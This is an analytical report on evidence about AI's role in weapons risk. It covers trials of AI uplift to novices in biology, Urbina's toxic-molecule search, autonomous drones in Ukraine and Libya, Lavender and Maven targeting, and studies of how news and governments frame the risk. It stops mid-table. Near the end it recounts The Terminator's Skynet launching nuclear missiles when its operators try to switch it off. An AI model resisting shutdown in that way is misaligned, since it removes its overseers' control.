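How much AI helps depends on which part of the work it makes easier. Suppose a project has five stages and a beginner has a 50% chance of getting through each, so the chance of finishing is about 3%. If AI raises the chance at every stage to 60%, the chance of finishing rises to about 8%. But if AI makes four stages certain and leaves the beginner with a 1% chance at the fifth, the chance of finishing is only 1%. An average improvement across many tasks is therefore of little use for estimating the chance of finishing unless it includes the hardest task.

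The result that first drew policymakers' attention concerned an early stage of weapons development, the search for candidate molecules. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022) describes how Fabio Urbina and colleagues set their company's drug-discovery software to look for toxic molecules instead of safe ones. In less than six hours, it listed about 40,000 that it predicted would be highly toxic, including known chemical weapons and many new compounds. The researchers made none of them. Some may be impossible to make, and others may be less toxic than predicted.

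The Future of Life Institute's warning about thousands of new chemical weapons closely resembles Urbina's result, which is real but only partly supports the warning. Terrorists already had poisons available to them. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained chemists and a known nerve agent, and its attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed about a dozen people. The hard parts were making the agent well and spreading it, and a list of molecules helps with neither. New compounds would be more useful to a government that wants to evade inspectors who check for known ones. The result is therefore a better reason to update the watch-lists than to expect chemical attacks by amateurs.

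### Trials with beginners

Researchers can test directly whether AI helps by giving it to some people and not to others. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, did this in 2024 with teams that planned imaginary biological attacks, and found no significant difference between the plans of teams with and without language models. Two trials published in February 2026 used better models and harder tasks, and their results seem to contradict each other.

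In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet. Both groups worked on eight sets of computer-based biology problems relevant to security, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, they also beat experts who had only the internet. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices were evidently not getting all the help the models could give. The effect could grow as people learn to use the models, or as the models need less guidance.

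*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) moved the comparison into a laboratory. In this randomized trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together model the work of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the workflow, compared with five of the 76 without it. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers' best estimate was that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, but plausible values ranged from 0.74, which would mean AI lowered the success rate, to 2.62.

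With only nine completions in all, this trial would probably not have detected a doubling of the success rate, so it does not show that AI was useless. It is good evidence against the stronger claim that the AI of mid-2025 could quickly turn beginners into competent virologists, because more than 90% of both groups failed. Its results are compatible with those of Zhang's trial because the tasks were different. Zhang's participants had to read, calculate and choose answers, which language models do well, while the people in the laboratory also had to carry out physical procedures.

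For now, a lack of practical skill seems to be the main limit on beginners. It would limit trained biologists much less, and neither trial measured how much AI helps them. They may be the greater worry, although there are far fewer of them. The laboratory trial is also more than a year behind the technology. A model that can watch the work through a camera and correct mistakes might help with the practical part too, but only a new trial can show whether it does.

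Companies run their own tests and publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. In May 2025, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4 that people who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet. Two months later, OpenAI wrote in its system card for ChatGPT agent that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but was adding safeguards as a precaution. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of an expert review chaired by Bengio, major developers released models with stronger safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

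"Could not rule out" is a sensible reason for caution, because if a company waits for proof, the proof may come from an attack. But it is not a finding that chatbots have made it possible for anyone to obtain biological weapons. Anthropic's trial scored written plans, so it is much closer to Zhang's experiment than to the laboratory experiment.

Safeguards on chatbots also don't cover specialized scientific software like the software Urbina used. According to BISI's summary, only 3% of 375 biological AI tools in one survey had any safeguards. Among the best-performing tools, 23% had a high potential for misuse, and most of those were fully open source, so anyone can download them. These tools take more expertise to use than a chatbot does, so they are more useful to trained biologists, whom neither trial tested, than to beginners.

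## What AI weapons and targeting systems have done in war

Evidence from the battlefield is messier than evidence from experiments because nobody can fight the same war both with and without AI. Most of it also comes from interested parties, namely armies, their enemies and companies that sell drones. But it concerns real weapons and deaths, and by late 2026 there is enough of it to check several of the warnings.

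### Libya

The first case to make headlines was in Libya in 2020, when government forces with Turkish support drove back the army of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. In March 2021 the United Nations Panel of Experts on Libya wrote that remotely piloted aircraft or lethal autonomous weapons, such as the Turkish Kargu-2, had hunted down Haftar's retreating convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. According to the panel, its users had programmed it to attack without a data link to an operator, a capability the panel called "fire, forget and find".

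Many newspapers reported this as the first time a robot had decided to kill a person, but the panel described no particular attack by a Kargu and did not say that one had killed anybody. The panel's use of "or" also leaves open which weapons hit the convoys. The manufacturer, STM, whose advertising had stressed machine learning, replied that the drone attacks only when an operator presses a button. Both accounts could be true of a drone with two modes, and nobody has published evidence of which mode the operators used. Kallenborn wrote at the time that somebody had "quite possibly" used a killer robot, which is still a fair assessment.

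### Drones in Ukraine

Most of the AI in Ukrainian and Russian drones steers them to a target rather than choosing one. Both armies jam radio signals so heavily that many drones lose contact with their pilots before they reach the target. The usual solution is "last-mile autonomy", in which an operator picks a target on a screen, software locks onto it, and the drone finishes the attack alone if the link breaks. Because a person chose the target, such a drone is not an autonomous weapon.

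Both sides now routinely use AI guidance. Ukraine's defense ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Russia's Molniya, a cheap drone made of foam and plywood, comes with a simple version of the software as standard, and Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of one model in September 2025. But drones with any autonomous functions are a small share of the millions the two sides have used, according to an estimate based on battlefield reports in the weapons specialist Amy McAuliffe's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (Salon, 2026).

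Drones that choose their own targets are much rarer. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, judged that drones with machine vision could not yet tell targets apart on their own. That judgment is now out of date, though the evidence against it varies in quality.

The weakest evidence is about a Ukrainian trial in 2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer, says that ten drones in "Terminator mode" cut their radio links near the town of Chasiv Yar, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) traces the claim to him alone, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. In remarks to New Scientist quoted in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, he said that the drones sent back no video. He therefore can't have watched them choose targets,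 and Salon says they may have been following a preset program. His company has not repeated the trial. According to Tom's Hardware, one academic concluded that the trial must have shown that drones fight better with people in the loop, but Ukraine's ban on letting drones make the final decision to attack people could also explain why the company stopped.

The evidence about a Russian drone called the V2U is better. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, concludes that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous drone in combat. Ukrainian specialists who examined V2Us from October and November 2025 found a computer able to recognize targets but no modem or other way to contact an operator. The study also describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us detected a group of vehicles and civilians,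 left their planned route, circled and attacked. This would be the most alarming episode in the record if nobody was directing the drones. But V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 still had modems for the mobile phone network, so the seven drones may have had them too, and an operator may have seen the group and directed the attack.

### Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

On July 6, 2026, about six Russian Molniya drones flew toward a gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometers from the front. One struck the wall of an apartment building and killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men.

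Ukrainian investigators believe that no person chose the final target, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times investigation published on August 24. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and they sent no radio signals. Each carried a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Its contents were not encrypted, so specialists could read which kinds of object the software was trained to attack. The investigators think an operator programmed the flight to the gas station and the drone then looked for something to hit there, probably propane tanks.

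This case is the best documented, but the evidence has gaps. The investigators work for a country at war with Russia, the drone's owner. They say they examined the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, but the Times' reporters photographed computers from two other drones, and Meduza points out that the fatal drone's wreckage does not appear in the article. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told the Times that these were the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. CSIS had mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U earlier in the year, so whether these deaths were the first depends on the standard of documentation.

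The extent of the drone's autonomy is also debatable. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) and *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026) cover the same attack, and the latter reports that operators had directed the drone toward a specific place. McAuliffe therefore calls it a less comprehensive form of autonomous targeting than the V2U's. It would probably still count as autonomous under the description that diplomats adopted in September, because the operators seem to have specified a class of object and left the software to find one. But people had decided to attack a gas station in a city, and the software selected a target only within that small site.

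The drone also missed its target. Its software had not selected the three people who died, and a human pilot could have missed too. The attack is strong evidence that Russia uses weapons that select their own targets, but much weaker evidence that autonomous targeting caused these three deaths.

### What wreckage can show

Investigators usually have only fragments to work with, and each kind of evidence answers a different question.

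| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna or modem | Nobody steered the drone or changed its target in flight | Whether someone chose the exact target before launch |
| A camera and an onboard computer | The drone could have recognized objects | Which program it was running |
| Readable software | What kinds of object the drone could look for | Whether it hit what it had selected |
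| Video of the strike | How the drone moved | Who or what was steering, unless experts can tell from the movements |
| The attacker's own logs | Who chose what, and when | Very little, but the attacker keeps them |

The first row causes the most confusion. A cruise missile can also fly to its target without contacting anyone, but a person has given it the coordinates. The missing antenna at Zaporizhzhia would therefore have proved little if the software had not been readable. Hindustan Times notes that a drone with last-mile autonomy and one that chooses its own target can have the same body, camera and computer. An army that encrypts the computer will hide which kind of drone it is.

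Analysts can sometimes use video to correct claims about a weapon's autonomy. According to reports based on information from its maker, Russia's Lancet drone hit fast Ukrainian sea drones, which suggested that software had guided the last part of the attack. But Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the maneuvers looked like those of a human pilot.

Reports may therefore overstate or understate the number of fully autonomous attacks. Manufacturers have reason to exaggerate what their drones can do, and a government that has banned such attacks has reason not to disclose them. Ukrainian officials say Russia has been testing such drones over Zaporizhzhia since May and launching them in waves, so there may have been many attacks that killed nobody or left no readable evidence. Ukraine says it has tested a drone in Crimea that selects targets without a radio link, and nobody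 has reported deaths from those attacks.

### Israeli targeting software in Gaza

Wreckage cannot show whether an analyst or a program proposed a target, because the bomb leaves the same crater either way. Evidence of AI targeting support therefore has to come from people who used the software.

In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, reported interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. They said it gave nearly every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, based on signs such as belonging to a chat group with a known militant or often changing phones. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds reviewing each suspect, mainly to check that the target was a man, although an internal check had found that about 10% of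 the suspects were misidentified. A second system, The Gospel, proposed buildings as targets.

If that error rate held for the whole list, some 3,700 people were on it by mistake. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Such a review would be human approval in form only, because 20 seconds is too short to find out whether a man belongs to Hamas.

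The Israeli army rejects this account. It told The Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. The two descriptions are closer than they sound, because a database that combines sources could also produce a ranking. The two sides mainly disagree about what officers did with the results, and nobody outside the army has seen its records. Six people's accounts of the same practice are fairly good evidence that it existed, but they can't establish how many deaths resulted from it.

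They also cannot separate the software's errors from the army's choices. The same officers said that their superiors allowed the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on a single junior militant. If that is true, the policy could have killed far more civilians than Lavender's mistakes, and it would have killed them even if everyone on Lavender's list had been a militant. The software would have supplied enough names for the army to apply the policy thousands of times.

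### Maven in Syria, Somalia and Iran

The American system has a longer history. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 strike in the Syrian village of Barisha, during the raid on the Islamic State's leader. Software from Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for analyzing images with AI, correctly detected a vehicle that American observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men who, according to the survivor, were farm workers on their way home. The software could not identify the people in the vehicle, and those who acted on its detection evidently didn't find out who they were. The military rejected the survivor's claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

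Shabibi also looked at Somalia, where American forces introduced Maven in December 2017, and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians. The article's title says that harm increased, but AI was not necessarily the cause. President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes there nine months earlier, and the number of strikes that used Maven is still secret.

The largest known use of AI targeting began on February 28, 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Manson (2026), *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*. The White House later counted 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition*.

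Officers used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence. It included Anthropic's Claude, although Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use the model. *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (Anews, 2026) reports that unnamed sources told The Washington Post the system had proposed hundreds of targets before the attack, given their coordinates and ranked them. Central Command, which ran the campaign, described a smaller role on the record. Its spokesman told Manson that AI did the first screening of data so that people could concentrate on analysis and verification. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026), an opinion article, says Maven "supported" almost all of 13,500 American strikes, but "supported" could mean anything from proposing a target to showing it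 on a map.

A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but this doesn't show how long officers spent on each, because many people work at once and armies prepare their opening strikes in advance. The total alone doesn't measure the effect of AI either. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, called the opening nearly double the scale of the 2003 assault on Iraq, which the United States planned without such software.

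Hurried reviews are more likely later in a war, when planners need new targets every day. Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian account of the American reporting, describes a system that lets about 20 people do in a few hours what took 2,000 analysts weeks. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, following The Guardian, reports that the American military aims to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour with AI. If 20 people made them, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

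### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike destroyed a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a toll of 156 dead, including 120 children, while Money.bg gives more than 165. According to people familiar with the Pentagon's preliminary findings, an American Tomahawk cruise missile probably hit the school because planners used old coordinates. The building had been separate from a neighboring military site since about 2017, and satellite images showed bright murals on its walls.

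Several news organizations have also blamed the Iran school strike on ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its findings, so AI's role is unknown. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites a Ukrainian drone developer who saw the strike as a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. But the strike doesn't seem to have been semi-autonomous, since a Tomahawk flies to fixed coordinates that people give it.

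Outdated data can lead to deadly mistakes even without AI. In 1999 American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after planners mistook it for a Yugoslav military agency and their databases failed to show that the embassy had moved. AI may increase the number of targets, and a team that checks hundreds a day is much less likely to notice murals on a wall than one that checks ten. Larry Lewis, who used to advise the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up such errors if it only copies what armies already do. He also said that armies rarely ask for software features that protect civilians, though a program that compared old coordinates with recent images might have caught this mistake.

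### What armies gain

The best military argument for onboard AI is that it defeats jamming. A drone that sends no radio signals also doesn't reveal where its operator is. Bondar wrote in March 2025 that AI-guided drones could often achieve their objective with one or two per target instead of eight or nine, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025). The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, says its guidance module makes a drone two to five times as likely to hit and adds 10% to 20% to its price. If so, the cost of each hit falls by 40% to 78%. But the company sells the module, and it is unclear whether drones with and without it flew against equally difficult targets. Both armies keep buying the technology, though, which they probably wouldn't do if it didn't work.

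Almost all of that gain comes from last-mile autonomy, in which a person still chooses the target. A drone that chooses its own target can also search beyond radio range, and one person can launch many of them, but errors build up unnoticed. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that a drone flying 200 kilometers alone could go wrong on the way and threaten friendly troops or civilians. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* also found that human oversight was still critical in decisions to attack.

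The case for letting a weapon act without a person is stronger in defense, because there may be only seconds to respond and the target is a machine. In January 2024 the American destroyer *Gravely* used its Phalanx gun to shoot down a cruise missile that the Houthi movement in Yemen had fired and that had come within about a mile of the ship. Evidence about newer AI defenses against drones is thinner. A co-founder of the arms company Anduril said its technology, mainly for air defense, was in use in the Iran war, but gave no results showing how well it worked.

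Precision is a more doubtful benefit, because hitting the chosen target more often can spare bystanders but does not protect the people inside a school if the school is the chosen target. Greater speed did not bring victory over Iran. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, and in November Iran was still attacking American forces. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success.

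### The record and the framings

Militaries have used AI on a large scale mainly to propose targets to people, and now also to guide large numbers of drones to targets that people have chosen. Fully autonomous attacks remain a small part of the record. Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026) reported in November that fully autonomous weapons were not yet in widespread use.

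Nobody has carried out the predicted mass killing with drones that choose their own victims. The highest death tolls linked to AI come from Gaza, where people approved the targets and pilots dropped many of the bombs. Those deaths weaken the hope that human approval would keep the numbers down. They also support a concern about scale that people tend to overlook when they frame the risk as mass killing by autonomous weapons.

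If the officers' account is right, the dignity framing fits Lavender better than it fits Zaporizhzhia. By their account, Lavender reduced each man to a score, and 20 seconds was too short to consider whether he should die. Kokhanovskyy's trial, if it happened as he says, would be the clearest case of the wrong that Heyns described, though its victims were lawful targets because they were soldiers in a battle.

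The arms-race framing describes the drone war well. Jamming led Russia to fly drones on fiber-optic cables and Ukraine to put AI on board its drones, and both sides now test weapons that choose their own targets. The Australian Institute of International Affairs article argues that an army that can find more targets will want more missiles. It notes that the US Navy asked for a 1,200% increase in Tomahawk production after the Iran campaign, but concedes that there is no evidence that targeting software caused that demand.

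There is very little evidence for or against the lost-control framing. No known war has started or spread because an autonomous weapon fired by mistake, but this is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If something has not happened in *n* independent trials, its rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at 95% confidence. Suppose there had been 10,000 fully autonomous attacks and none had set off a wider war. The chance per attack could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, and at that rate, forces that made 100,000 such attacks a year would set off about 30 wider wars a year on average.

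Even this calculation assumes that future attacks will resemble past ones. In nearly all known cases, one side sent drones against targets on the ground in a war that had already begun. Altmann and Sauer feared a crisis in which two swarms face each other before anyone has fired. No such confrontation is on record, so *n* is still zero for that danger.

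## How news, fiction, campaigns and government papers describe the risk

In recent wars, armies have used AI mainly to propose targets and steer drones toward them. Public debate is more often about killer robots and arms races. Researchers have tried to measure how often each of these framings appears in print by collecting many texts, deciding which words or arguments mark each framing, and counting the texts that contain them.

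### Killer robots and the AI race in American news

*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) gives a detailed count of how news articles framed AI, including autonomous weapons, but it covers 2012 to 2020 and is now dated. The researchers, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research center, took 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources and kept the 125,567 that mentioned AI. They then used a program to search these for signs of four frames.

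An article counted as "Killer Robots" if it mentioned AI along with a term such as "autonomous weapons", "slaughterbots", "laws of war", "threat to humanity" or "existential risk", or if "ban" appeared near a mention of AI. It counted as "AI Competition" if a term such as "arms race", "battle", "rivalry" or "Sputnik" appeared within 20 characters of a mention of AI. The other two frames were about lost jobs and new wealth. An article could belong to more than one frame.

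| Frame | Articles, 2012–2020 | Articles in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 | Year of highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% | 2015 |
| World Without Work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% | 2015 |
| Economic Gold Rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% | 2018 |
| Killer Robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% | 2015 |

Only 2.6% of the AI articles fitted any of the four frames. Most of the rest reported company results, advertised a product or mentioned AI in passing.

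In 2015 Killer Robots was almost as common as AI Competition, but by 2020 it was the rarest of the four. Imbrie and colleagues suggest that early worries about military AI had become less salient. Killer Robots' share of AI coverage did fall, but the number of articles grew. There were 96 in 2020, twice the yearly average of 48 over the previous eight years. The share fell because writing about everything else in AI grew much faster. Even the growth in articles is uncertain, since the database's sources changed over the years and the researchers did not adjust for that.

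They link the 2015 peak to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, though the open letter from thousands of AI researchers that July probably helped too. They also suggest that *Slaughterbots* may explain a small rise in 2017. But the film came out in mid-November, and Elon Musk and more than a hundred other technology founders had published a letter about autonomous weapons in August. The letter is at least as likely a cause, and Musk is the person the Killer Robots articles mention most often.

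The two frames also cover more than their names suggest. The term "existential risk" would match an article about superintelligence that doesn't mention weapons, and "ban" could match one about a city's ban on facial recognition. The Killer Robots total therefore can't show how much of the coverage was about mass killing, loss of control or dignity. AI Competition includes rivalry between companies as well as between states. Three press release services, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, supplied 509 of the 1,702 articles in AI Competition, or 30%, but only 36 of the 480 in Killer Robots.

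The balance also differed between publications. *The New York Times* ran 121 Killer Robots articles and 105 on AI Competition, while Politico ran 3 and 32. Someone who read only the *Times* could reasonably have thought killer robots were the main story.

Keyword searches also miss relevant articles. The researchers checked 250 AI articles that the program had left out and found that six (2.4%) belonged in one of the frames. At that rate, the roughly 122,000 articles left out would include about 2,900 that belonged in a frame. The search found 3,207, so it may have missed nearly half of the relevant articles, though an estimate based on only six misses is very rough.

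Imbrie and colleagues warn that the media could undermine international work on AI standards and safety if they converge on a story of competition. That could happen, but their counts do not show that it did. A framing may be common because editors like it, because readers already believe it, or because companies pay to distribute it. To find out whether it persuades anyone, researchers have to ask people, preferably after showing different people different texts. A rare framing may also matter a great deal if its few readers write the policy.

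### What later studies of the news add

*Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) examines articles from one quality newspaper and one tabloid from each of four countries: the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. The articles date from November 2020 to November 2022, ending about two weeks before the release of ChatGPT. Of 2,594 articles that mentioned AI, 1,588 presented some interpretation of it. Eleven trained coders recorded what each interpretation was, who offered it and whether it favored AI. The researchers then had software analyze the same articles and compared the results.

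The most common frame, at 35.5%, was progress, which covers descriptions of AI as a practical help or a concrete danger. Ethics and morality was the rarest of the six frames the researchers had defined in advance. Journalists supplied 62.6% of the interpretations, people from business 13.4% and scientists 11.5%. Soldiers and judges, whom the researchers put in one group, supplied only a marginal share.

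None of the six frames is about weapons. An article on military AI could be classed under ethics if it asked whether machines should kill, under public accountability if it called for regulation, and under a frame called "boon and bane" if it imagined machines wiping out humanity. The low share for ethics therefore doesn't show that newspapers ignored the moral case against autonomous weapons. Zai and colleagues cite earlier research that found ethical frames to be more common in coverage of military AI than elsewhere.

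The comparison of methods is the most useful part of the study for judging such counts. The coders found that politicians supplied 3.2% of the voices in the debate, while the software put the figure at 32.8%. The coders counted politicians only if they offered an interpretation of AI, but the software counted any politician who was the grammatical subject of a sentence, so a report that a president had landed in Geneva would qualify. The coders also found mostly favorable views of progress and the economy where the software found mostly unfavorable ones. The software could not distinguish alarming words from alarming arguments, and even an article about AI that detects cancer early contains many alarming words.

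Human coders are not perfectly reliable either. In a test of how consistently they assigned frames, they scored 0.70 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. That is acceptable for this kind of research, but low enough that small differences between frames deserve little weight.

In October 2026, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans published a much larger study, *Method, Mind, and Morality*. They analyzed millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts about AI and interviewed 57 people who work in the field, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. Their software grouped the texts by topic, and the interviewees explained what the topics meant to them and how those topics were changing. The researchers identified three main debates: whether people design AI from the top down or it emerges from huge amounts of computation, whether it is a tool or something like a mind,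 and how people should use it, above all whether to speed up or slow down its development.

None of the three debates is about weapons. The last comes closest, because slowing development is an obvious remedy for someone who fears an AI takeover. It does much less for someone who fears swarms of cheap drones, which need no further advance in the most powerful models. If public talk about AI and danger has moved toward the pace of development, the lost-control framing fits that talk better than the mass-killing framing does. But the interviewees all worked in AI and may care more about the pace of development than other people do.

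Also in October 2026, *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) reported a "cautionary bias" in North American news stories about AI, compared with stories from the rest of the world. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that frames about threats were becoming less common in American news. The mood may have changed since 2020, or the two studies may have measured different things, because a story can teach a cautious lesson without using any of the words on a list.

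### The campaign's two ways of putting it

Human Rights Watch, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and five other organizations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, later shortened to Stop Killer Robots, in October 2012. The name borrows from science fiction, but the campaign's own texts rely at least as much on the drier phrase "meaningful human control". In a handbook for its members, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020) stated its goal as a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons, then offered "the positive way of framing this goal", which was to keep meaningful human control over weapons and the use of force.

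A ban on fully autonomous weapons would leave AI targeting support legal, while a demand for meaningful human control over the use of force could also cover an officer who approves names from a list at 20 seconds each. The demand for control is therefore broader. It is also easier for a government to accept, because "control" can mean very different things, as it does to Austria and Russia.

The word "pre-emptive" is dated because it implies that the weapons do not exist yet. That was reasonable when the handbook came out in February 2020, but after the reports from Libya and Zaporizhzhia, a campaign that stresses prevention risks sounding too late or unaware of the news. The newer complaint about "digital dehumanisation" avoids this problem because it applies to weapons already in use as well as to future ones.

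Solovyeva and Hynek (2023), in *When stigmatization does not work*, examined the campaign's first decade and accused it of "over-securitization". In political science, securitizing an issue means presenting it as a threat so grave that it justifies exceptional measures, and they think the campaign overdid this. They question the belief that heavy stigma is always the best way to get a weapon banned, and point out that after ten years no international agreement had banned this one.

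The lack of a treaty is weak evidence for their view. The CCW's consensus rule lets any government block a ban, whatever language campaigners use to describe the weapons. The campaign against anti-personnel mines also relied heavily on stigma, and it got its treaty in about five years, after supportive governments left the consensus forum to negotiate elsewhere. But mines had already maimed many people whom campaigners could photograph. Opponents of killer robots had to stigmatize something most people had seen only in films, which plausibly made the alarm harder to sustain.

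The campaign's phrase seems to have spread more widely in the news than mentions of the campaign itself. AI companies made up 31.5% of the organizations mentioned in the Killer Robots articles, American government bodies 25% and non-governmental organizations 4.6%. Google came up most often, likely in part because its employees protested in 2018 against its work on Project Maven.

### The stories that governments tell

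Government strategy papers usually have a different hero. *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)* (Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach, 2026) examines 81 official documents that the United States, China and the European Union published between 2016 and mid-2023. It treats each power's papers as a story and identifies the setting, the characters and the direction of the plot.

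In the American story, the United States is the leader and China is the challenger, a threat to American security and prosperity and to a "free and open" international order. Europe appears as a friend, but a difficult one because it favors regulation. The goal is to win the AI race, or at least not lose it, partly to keep military superiority.

China's public documents on AI focus on catching up. They describe AI as a historic opportunity for national "rejuvenation" and set a goal for the country to become the leading AI power by 2030. They treat the United States, mostly by implication, as the power to overtake, and they discuss the economy and society more than weapons. Because the researchers could read only public documents, this is evidence of how China wishes to present itself, but not of what its army plans.

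The European Union also wants to be competitive, but accepts that it will be one leader among several. It hopes that trustworthy AI will become a European trademark, and it gives more space to democracy and fundamental rights than the others do. Defense is mainly a matter for its member governments, so its AI papers probably contain less about weapons than American ones.

The main characters in all three stories are powers, and they stand to gain or lose largely rank. Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues argue that status is part of what makes AI leadership attractive, much as it was with earlier prestigious technologies. Humanity as a whole is not a character, which is the clearest difference between the arms-race framing and the campaigners' warnings. This difference helps explain why the two sides often fail to address each other's concerns, since a warning that everybody will lose has little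 force in a story about which power comes first.

The risk of confrontation varies across the race. The researchers see the most risk in the contest for chips, data and computing power. They see less in the contest for skilled people, because the three rivals depend on one another for research. On standards, the rivals compete but also cooperate to some extent. A government can therefore believe it is in a race and still agree to certain rules, especially if it hopes to write them.

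This method can find a plot that a keyword search would miss, but it depends more on the reader, and another reader might have described the three stories differently. The documents also end in mid-2023, before the European Union's AI Act took effect and Donald Trump's second term began.

### From *R.U.R.* to *The Terminator*

Fiction depicted robot soldiers before engineers could build them. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labor. In the play, governments buy robots and use them to fight wars. The robots later rise up and kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do.

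Writers on AI weapons mention *The Terminator* (1984) more readily than any other film. In the story, the American military puts a computer network called Skynet in charge of its defenses, and Skynet starts a nuclear war. The 1991 sequel explains that Skynet fired missiles at Russia when its operators tried to switch it off, so that the Russian reply would kill them. Most of humanity dies from ordinary nuclear weapons and an ordinary plan for retaliation, while the red-eyed cyborg that people remember does very little of the killing. The film therefore illustrates the worry about AI in nuclear command fairly well, but it is a poor illustration of a drone that searches for propane tanks.

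The Terminator features less in the news than people often assume. Imbrie and colleagues left the word "terminator" out of their search because it brought in too many irrelevant articles. The word appeared in 71 of the 480 Killer Robots articles, or about 15%. Robots may also dominate news pictures less than critics suppose. In *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues examined 818 images that six German print publications had used with articles on AI. Their findings suggest that human figures were more prominent than humanoid robots.

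Fiction also influences what people think an autonomous weapon is. Bächle and Bareis (2025), in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, argue that because nobody agrees on a definition, people fill in the details from films, forecasts and national ambitions, then invest or make policy based on the result. Armed forces also use fiction deliberately. France's defense ministry, for example, has hired science-fiction writers to imagine future threats. Not all fiction warns against machines. A chapter on Japan in the book that Bächle and Bareis edited includes a comic about whether killer robots are coming, but also Astro Boy, a robot who has been a children's hero since the 1950s.

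Writers in 2026 used these stories for several purposes. Reports about the Ukrainian developer whose drones allegedly chose their own victims repeated the name "Terminator mode", which is a grim joke but also helps advertise the drones. The August study of weaponized AI narratives contrasted the monsters of science fiction with real weapons. Anews, Yeni Şafak and The News International all put "killer robots" in quotation marks in their headlines about the United Nations talks, which let them use the phrase without fully endorsing it.

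### The four framings compared

The table gives typical cases. Many speakers, Guterres among them, use more than one framing.

| Framing | Typical words | Who uses it | What "humanity" means | Remedy it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
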